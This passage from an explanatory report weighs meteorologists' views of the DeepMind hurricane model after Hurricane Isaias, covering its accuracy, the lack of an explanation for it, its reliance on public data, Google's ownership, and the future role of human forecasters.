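Meteorologists who commented on Isaias broadly agreed that the DeepMind model had become the best single guide to a hurricane's track. They worried about relying on it because nobody can fully explain why it is accurate, it needs data from public weather agencies to start a forecast, and a private company develops it. The forecasters who discussed the future did not expect AI to replace physics-based models or people.

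### How good did they think it was?

Press coverage began before anyone could check the forecasts. Lowry's newsletter links to a CNN article on the AI models from 8 October, the day before landfall, and to a New York Times article from 9 October. Most of the careful assessments came in the following weeks.

Lowry gave the strongest praise, telling Meszaros that the model was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". NHC's 2025 figures support that claim for track forecasts but not for intensity forecasts.

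Lowry also said that AI was bringing advances in one year that would once have taken ten. The DeepMind model was about a decade's progress ahead of the European physics-based ensemble, but that gain came from a single switch from one kind of model to another. A yearly gain of that size would require each new version to be much better than the last. In HurriLab's scores for Isaias, the current DeepMind versions were almost tied, although one storm is weak evidence for or against such gains.

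Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami was struck by how quickly the model had succeeded. New models usually need years of refinement, but this one, he said, "pretty much came out of the gate in first place". Wallace Hogsett saw "a big jump in skill" but told Lowry that no weather model would be perfect in his lifetime. While still at NHC, he had told the National Weather Service that traditional models did better in some cases in 2025.

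Dan Brown, who heads NHC's forecasting operations, said in eNCA's AFP report that the AI models seem good at "quickly predicting shifts in complex steering patterns". Isaias and Hurricane Imelda in 2025 both fit that description. Kearney's *How AI could help save lives this hurricane season* quotes the television meteorologist Jeff Berardelli, who noted that the DeepMind model consistently predicted Imelda would turn out to sea when most models predicted it would hit the Carolinas. Berardelli added that the Canadian and German physics-based models generally showed the turn too. Hurricane Lowell, in September 2026, fits less well, because NHC's forecasters settled on the right track sooner than the DeepMind model did.

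According to AFP, the model also showed that Isaias could become a tropical cyclone a full week before it formed. That would have been around 29 September, five days before a Tallahassee forecaster gave the disturbance a low chance of developing. But "could" is a weak claim for a system that produces up to 1,000 scenarios, since a few of them may contain a storm in many weeks of the season. Judging the forecast would require knowing how many scenarios included the storm and how often no storm formed after similar numbers did.

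NHC's director, Michael Brennan, was more reserved. He told Meszaros that the model still needs work, particularly on intensity. NHC's intensity errors have fallen by about half since Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, which Brennan attributes to better prediction models and better data from satellites and aircraft. Most of that progress came before NHC began using AI models in June 2025.

### Can forecasters trust a model they can't explain?

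McNoldy said that depending on the model makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable because "we like to know why you're getting the right answer". Lowry called such models a "black box" and pointed out that forecasters also don't know why the models get a forecast wrong. Understanding the errors matters more in practice, because a forecaster who knows that a model does poorly with shallow storms, for example, can discount it the next time one appears.

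The DeepMind model produces full weather maps, so a forecaster can see whether its high-pressure ridge is too weak or its trough arrives too late, as with a physics-based model. But the forecaster cannot see why the network moved the ridge as it did.

The model's developers can't fully explain its accuracy either. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that even a small version with a 111-kilometre grid does well, which surprised scientists. Lowry remarked that most people who build AI weather models are software engineers, not meteorologists. That is less true of DeepMind's model, because staff from NHC, the UK Met Office and the research institute CIRA co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

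The model seems most likely to fail in conditions that were rare or absent in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. That model could not forecast Category 5 storms, which suggests that it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones.

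*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes a similar problem. The AIMIP project compares AI models of the atmosphere that, like DeepMind's, learned from ERA5. These models do well at short forecasts, but when researchers raise the temperature of all the oceans by the same amount, the models give very different and mostly unreliable answers.

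Gavin's explanation is that the networks learn correlations and forecast as if these will continue. Weather usually resembles the weather a few hours earlier, so a network learns to predict that conditions will persist. If the sea suddenly becomes warmer, the network's forecast tends to stay the same, while a physics-based model would warm the air. Training on simulations with abrupt, almost random changes in sea temperature might help a network separate causes from coincidences, and physics-based models would have to produce those simulations.

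Isaias did not test whether the DeepMind model could forecast a storm or conditions more extreme than those in its training data, because the storm archive contains many Category 3 hurricanes and the training years included several very strong El Niños. Hurricane Melissa in 2025 was far more extreme. Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist at Fox Weather, told Kearney that the DeepMind model consistently forecast a Category 5 hurricane while other models' forecasts fluctuated. But the archive also contains Category 5 storms, so the Melissa forecast does not show that the model could forecast a hurricane stronger than any in its training data.

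There is also evidence that AI models can keep their advantage over physics-based models in dangerous weather. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the two DeepMind models they tested in operational form improved on the European physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, although they still forecast winds that were too weak.

NHC has responded to the lack of an explanation by testing the model. Its forecasters said they gave the DeepMind average extra weight for Isaias because of its record that year. NHC has long worked this way with statistical models, which rely on past relationships between a storm's behaviour and facts such as its location and the date. But while a person can read those relationships in a simple statistical model, they cannot in a network with 180 million adjustable values.

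A good record can establish that a model is usually right much sooner than it can rule out occasional large failures. If a model has a fixed chance p of failing badly on any storm, and the storms are independent, then

chance of no bad failure in n storms = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails badly on one storm in twenty has a 21% chance of forecasting 30 storms without a bad failure. Over 100 storms, the chance falls below 1%. If the failures occur only in unusual conditions, only the few storms in those conditions can reveal them.

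Frequent updates make this harder because a new version has no record of live forecasts. Its developers can test it only on past storms that they kept out of its training, and few of those remain if it was trained on the most recent seasons. They can train a second copy with an earlier cut-off date and test that, which checks the method but not the exact network that forecasters will use.

Forecasters can also compare the model with a physics-based one. Gavin writes that much of the trust in AI copies of climate models comes from being able to check their results directly against the original. This works less well for a live hurricane forecast, because a large disagreement between the DeepMind and physics-based models is a useful warning that one of them is wrong but doesn't show which. For Isaias, a forecaster who took the disagreement as a sign that the AI had failed would have chosen the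 worse track.

Hogsett told the National Weather Service that researchers are working on ways to show forecasters why an AI model gave a particular answer. He expected a more complete explanation in a few years. Until then, forecasters have strong reason to trust the model for storms like those in its record, but less reason to trust it for a storm unlike any of them.

### How much does the model depend on public data?

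Norcross told Kearney that weather centres turn the world's observations into different starting snapshots, and that the European centre's is the "gold standard". DeepMind's model and most other AI models start from it.

According to FOX Weather's *Google releases AI-based weather model aimed at improving hurricane forecasts*, Norcross advised the Google team that built the cyclone model, so he is well placed to know but is not an independent observer.

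The European snapshot is expensive to produce. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites ECMWF figures that put data assimilation, the process that creates the snapshot, at about 40% of the computing for ECMWF's operational forecasts. Assimilation also needs short forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, so the DeepMind model would lose its starting data if ECMWF switched off the physics-based model. The low cost of running an AI forecast therefore leaves out a large expense that public agencies bear.

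Norcross expects the next advance to be AI that does the assimilation itself. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE have attempted this with HealDA, which turns about 10 million observations from a 24-hour period into a global snapshot in less than a second on one processor. The ECMWF system that prepares starting states for its ensemble takes about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes.

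The snapshots are not yet as good. Gupta and colleagues write that weather forecast errors roughly double each day, which gives the approximation

error after t days ≈ starting error × 2ᵗ

A starting error twice as large therefore shortens lead time by one day, and one that is 50% larger shortens it by about 14 hours. Measured against ERA5, HealDA's errors in winds and temperatures high in the atmosphere were 50 to 100% larger than those of ECMWF's own snapshots. When the researchers gave HealDA's snapshots to existing AI forecasting models, the forecasts lost somewhat less than a day of lead time. A loss of that size could erase most of the DeepMind model's 27-hour lead over the European ensemble in its main track test.

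Better AI assimilation would remove only part of the dependence. HealDA was trained on ERA5, so a physics-based model still supplied its training examples. HealDA's errors also often jumped when observing systems failed, and its one-degree grid is much too coarse to describe a hurricane's core. Systems such as GraphDOP take a more radical approach, predicting future observations directly without making a gridded snapshot. Gupta and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and useful mainly at shorter lead times.

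DeepMind has taken a smaller step with WeatherNext 3, which uses the latest satellite images as well as such snapshots, though governments pay for those satellites too. The paper *WeatherNext 3* says in its abstract that models which start only from snapshots inherit the snapshots' biases and cannot use more recent observations.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that their work depends on public science. Tom Andersson, who worked on the cyclone model, told Nolan (2025), in *Weather forecasting is getting harder. DeepMind’s AI just passed a real test*, that progress in hurricane prediction came from the "quite radical and revolutionary technical openness" of meteorology. This dependence is not a defect in the model's forecasts, since the data arrive reliably every six hours. But a government could not justify cutting its weather balloons, aircraft or satellites by saying that AI now does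 the forecasting, because the AI forecasts would probably get worse too.

### Is it a problem that Google owns the model?

NHC and Google have agreed to work together on the company's models. They are already developing a successor to the current model, according to AFP, and Brennan's team regularly sends Google feedback. NHC added the current model to some of its blends in 2026. Local 10 reports that NOAA and Google are also experimenting with the 1,000-member ensemble as a source for NHC's wind-speed probabilities, which now come from a statistical program that generates 1,000 random storm scenarios. Each of these steps makes the model more useful to NHC and increases NHC's dependence on it.

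Google could change the model, charge for it or stop running it. A company also has less obligation than a public agency to explain itself. NHC publishes the reasoning behind each forecast and evaluates its own errors every year, while Google did not respond to Meszaros's questions about Isaias.

The open release in August 2026 reduces the risk, because an agency with suitable computers and ECMWF's starting data could run the released networks itself if Google withdrew. John Ten Hoeve, deputy director of NOAA's Weather Program Office, told Nolan that AI would "democratize weather modeling" because people can run trained models on a laptop in minutes. The full DeepMind model needs more memory than most laptops have, but a weather agency could easily afford the hardware.

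Released weights do not include future improvements, however, and they may become less accurate as ECMWF changes its assimilation system and the snapshots come to differ from those the networks trained on. Access to Google's newer work is more restricted, and users must submit a request form to get the experimental forecast data from WeatherNext 3.

The public agencies' own AI models are probably the better protection. NHC already uses those from ECMWF and the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA. They take little computing to run. NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model needs 0.3% as much as the physics-based version, so it could make more than 300 AI forecasts with the computing used for one conventional run.

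These models would have been a good substitute for forecasting Isaias's track, since only DeepMind's did better. Without Google, NHC would still have had AI forecasts on the eastern side of the split, although it might have given them less weight because their records were shorter or less impressive.

For intensity, NHC without DeepMind's model would have had to rely more on HAFS, its statistical aids and its own forecasters, because ECMWF has corrected its AI model's weak winds only in the single run, not in the ensemble. The loss would have been manageable, given how closely the official intensity forecasts already matched those of DeepMind's model. On this evidence, NHC benefits a good deal from the model but does not depend on it to issue good warnings.

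### Will AI replace physics-based models or forecasters?

Lowry wrote for Local 10 in June 2026 that conventional models would not disappear soon, because they supply the data that AI models train on. Brown made the same point after Isaias. NOAA was still investing in its physics-based global model and planned to release a new version in October 2026 with better hurricane track forecasts.

This argument supports keeping physics-based models for reconstructing past weather and preparing starting data. It is a weaker reason to keep running every physics-based forecast, especially the large ensembles that did badly on Isaias. Those forecasts can still improve a blend if their errors differ enough from the AI models' errors, but agencies will have to show that the improvement justifies the computing power. For climate questions, Gavin does not yet see AI models as an alternative, because they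 do not respond to carbon dioxide or explain why the climate changes.

Hogsett answered "a resounding no" when the National Weather Service asked whether AI would replace human forecasters. Brown said the specialist "becomes more important than ever", partly because individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one cycle to the next. Lowry called AI "a boon for our business", and DeepMind's Ferran Alet told Nolan that the aim was to enhance human forecasters. All four have an interest in saying this, since the forecasters are describing their own profession and Alet's team needs their cooperation.

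The case for human forecasters is weakest for track, where their judgement did not improve on the best model at most lead times in 2025. They add more when they use aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, or check the observations that go into the models. Brennan emphasised turning a forecast of the storm into a forecast of its hazards, which are "what people really need to pay attention to". Hogsett expects AI to take over some of the work of sifting data as well. Forecasters may therefore spend less time deciding where to draw the track, and more time judging which models to believe and telling people what the storm will do where they live.
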